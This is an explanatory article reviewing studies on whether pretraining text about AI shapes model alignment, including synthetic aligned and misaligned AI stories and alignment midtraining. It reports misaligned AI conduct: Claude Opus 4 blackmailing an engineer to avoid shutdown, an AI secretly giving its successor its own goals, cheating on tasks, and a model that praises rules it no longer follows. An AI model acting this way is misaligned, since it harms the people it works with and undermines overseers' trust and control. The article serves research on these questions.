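To measure models' behaviour, Tice and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions from articles, interviews and textbooks on AI safety. Each question described a situation and offered two actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the model's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, other language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chose the aligned action in a similar situation, and about as many in which it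 chose the misaligned one. These documents included news reports, research papers, science fiction and other kinds of text. The models wrote no documents for the 1,503 questions based on textbooks, which served as a held-out test.

| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
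| Unfiltered, plus misbehaving AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The stories of good behaviour had by far the largest effect. Memorising the right answers can't fully explain this, because the rate fell as much on the held-out questions. The stories of misbehaviour raised the rate by six points on the questions they matched and not at all on the others.

Tice and colleagues presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The unfiltered model's 45% is close to that, and a score of 51% doesn't show a preference for misbehaviour. A cautious reading is that ordinary web text left the model with little preference either way on the article questions, and that stories about well-behaved AI gave it a strong one. Filtering also helped, which suggests that existing text about AI pushed the model towards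 misbehaviour.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same later training, which included 2.15 million example conversations, about 150,000 of them on safety, and then pairs of better and worse answers. The positive stories still helped after this training. When the prompt also asked for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the model trained on those stories chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

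The harm from the negative stories did not last through later training. Afterwards, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model, with or without that prompt. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. They had the resources for only one training run per model, so chance may explain part of the reversal. Still, the result suggests that the number of negative stories in a corpus is not a reliable guide to how the finished chatbot will act.

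Timing also mattered. Adding 500 million tokens of positive stories in a short extra round at the end of pretraining worked nearly as well as adding about ten times as many throughout, with misaligned rates of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively after later training. Negative stories did more lasting damage when they came late, which resembles the *Hubble* result on memorization.

Tice and colleagues varied the amount and tone of text about AI, but not the number of reprints. They used thousands of differently worded documents for each question, so their results don't show what 2,800 copies of a single story would do. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, repetition was enough to implant plausible beliefs, but whether the same holds for behaviour is unknown. The models Tice and colleagues tested are also small, and choosing between two printed options is much simpler than acting as an agent.

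### How easily later examples override the stories

No exact replication of the study seems to have appeared, but Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment with larger models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about AI systems that assign ships to trade routes. The systems followed a charter of fair rules in one set of documents and chose whatever made the most money in another.

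Baines and colleagues then tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the two conflicted. The largest model, when trained on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, followed it 90% of the time. The documents determined which motive the model learned from the ambiguous examples, as one would expect from Tice and colleagues' results.

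The effect was fragile. When 2% of the tuning examples (164 of 8,192) clearly favoured profit, the rate fell from 90% to 13%. In conversation, the model still described and endorsed the charter as readily as before, repeating what the documents had taught it about AI even though it now acted on the contrary examples. This is another reason to distrust models' accounts of themselves.

The documents also had a limited effect on whether models followed rules that no tuning example covered. The largest model followed two such rules 53% of the time after reading about them, compared with 19% for a model that had read unrelated text. Since released chatbots go through far more tuning than this, a general impression of AI from news stories may have little effect on their behavior, except in situations the tuning didn't cover.

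### The argument over blackmail

Anthropic believes that text about AI has influenced its own models' behaviour. In a test with a fictional scenario, published in 2025, AI agents learned of a plan to shut them down and could blackmail an engineer. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer up to 96% of the time, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. In a post on X quoted in Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

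The evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer report by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026). At the time, nearly all of Claude's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, not tasks in which it used tools and acted alone. Kutasov and colleagues argue that in the blackmail test Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and on stories about well-behaved AI cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though none of the stories was about blackmail.

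This shows that text about AI can change how a large commercial model acts. It is weaker evidence about the original cause, because a remedy can work without reversing whatever went wrong. A forum post, *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, raises this objection and suggests that Claude could have learned blackmail from stories about people, such as an employee afraid of losing a job, and that many positive stories would have overwhelmed that lesson too. A commenter replied that the result at least shows that expectations from pretraining affect the behaviour and survive ordinary tuning. Both points can be true. Nobody has reported retraining Claude without the stories about evil AI, which would test Anthropic's claim directly.

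Evidence from Google points to tuning. In the experiment on date disbelief, Google DeepMind's team also found that Gemini 3 Flash blackmailed far more after tuning on responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro than after tuning on Olmo's responses to the same prompts. The team thinks the Gemini responses pass on a general tendency to play roles. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that models with only pretraining and instruction tuning scored much like the released versions on safety tests, so reinforcement learning seems to have contributed little. The team warns against applying this result to other companies' models.

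These findings show that models pretrained on the same text about AI can behave quite differently, depending on a fairly small set of later tuning examples. Web text could still play a role in Gemini's behaviour, because a tuning example may bring out a character that the model learned in pretraining.

AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training affects a model's behavior much more than stories about AI do. The group publishes scenarios in which AI escapes human control, so it has a stake in the answer. Its main example is an experiment in which Claude read invented documents about its own habit of cheating on tasks and then cheated more, until fairly simple later training removed most of the effect. The group also argues that one more story makes up a negligible part of the training text. This assumes each story appears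 only once. A scenario that hundreds of sites quote, summarize and reword takes up more of the text, though probably still a tiny share.

The balance may change as training methods do. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* says that models learn to simulate characters during pretraining, and that longer training after that stage might make them less like characters of any kind. Turner himself, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, told Transformer for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical".

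### Copying and tone in AI news

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how often outlets copy news about AI, or of how the tone of that news changes once copies are removed. The blocklist figure from Tice and colleagues combines neutral pages with negative ones, and fiction with news, so it can't replace either measurement.

A researcher could use the CC-News index from Lazzaroni and colleagues to count the reprints of a few hundred reports about AI and compare them with the counts for reports on other subjects from the same weeks. The researcher could then rate the tone of the collection twice, once with every article and once with one article from each copy chain. If alarming stories are reprinted more than reassuring ones, the full collection would be gloomier than the original reporting. It could also be more positive, because companies' announcements of new products spread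 through press releases.

Most fiction about AI concerns invented machines, but news reports on the blackmail test say that a real system, Claude, tried to blackmail people. Later models named Claude may be trained on these reports. AI Futures Project mentions an expert who worries more about text on a named model than about text on AI in general, because a later model might identify with the named one.

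Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail in that test, even though the newer ones were probably trained on some of the coverage. But their safety training had also improved, and a model trained on descriptions of a famous test may recognize it, so we can't tell from the scores what the models learned from the coverage.
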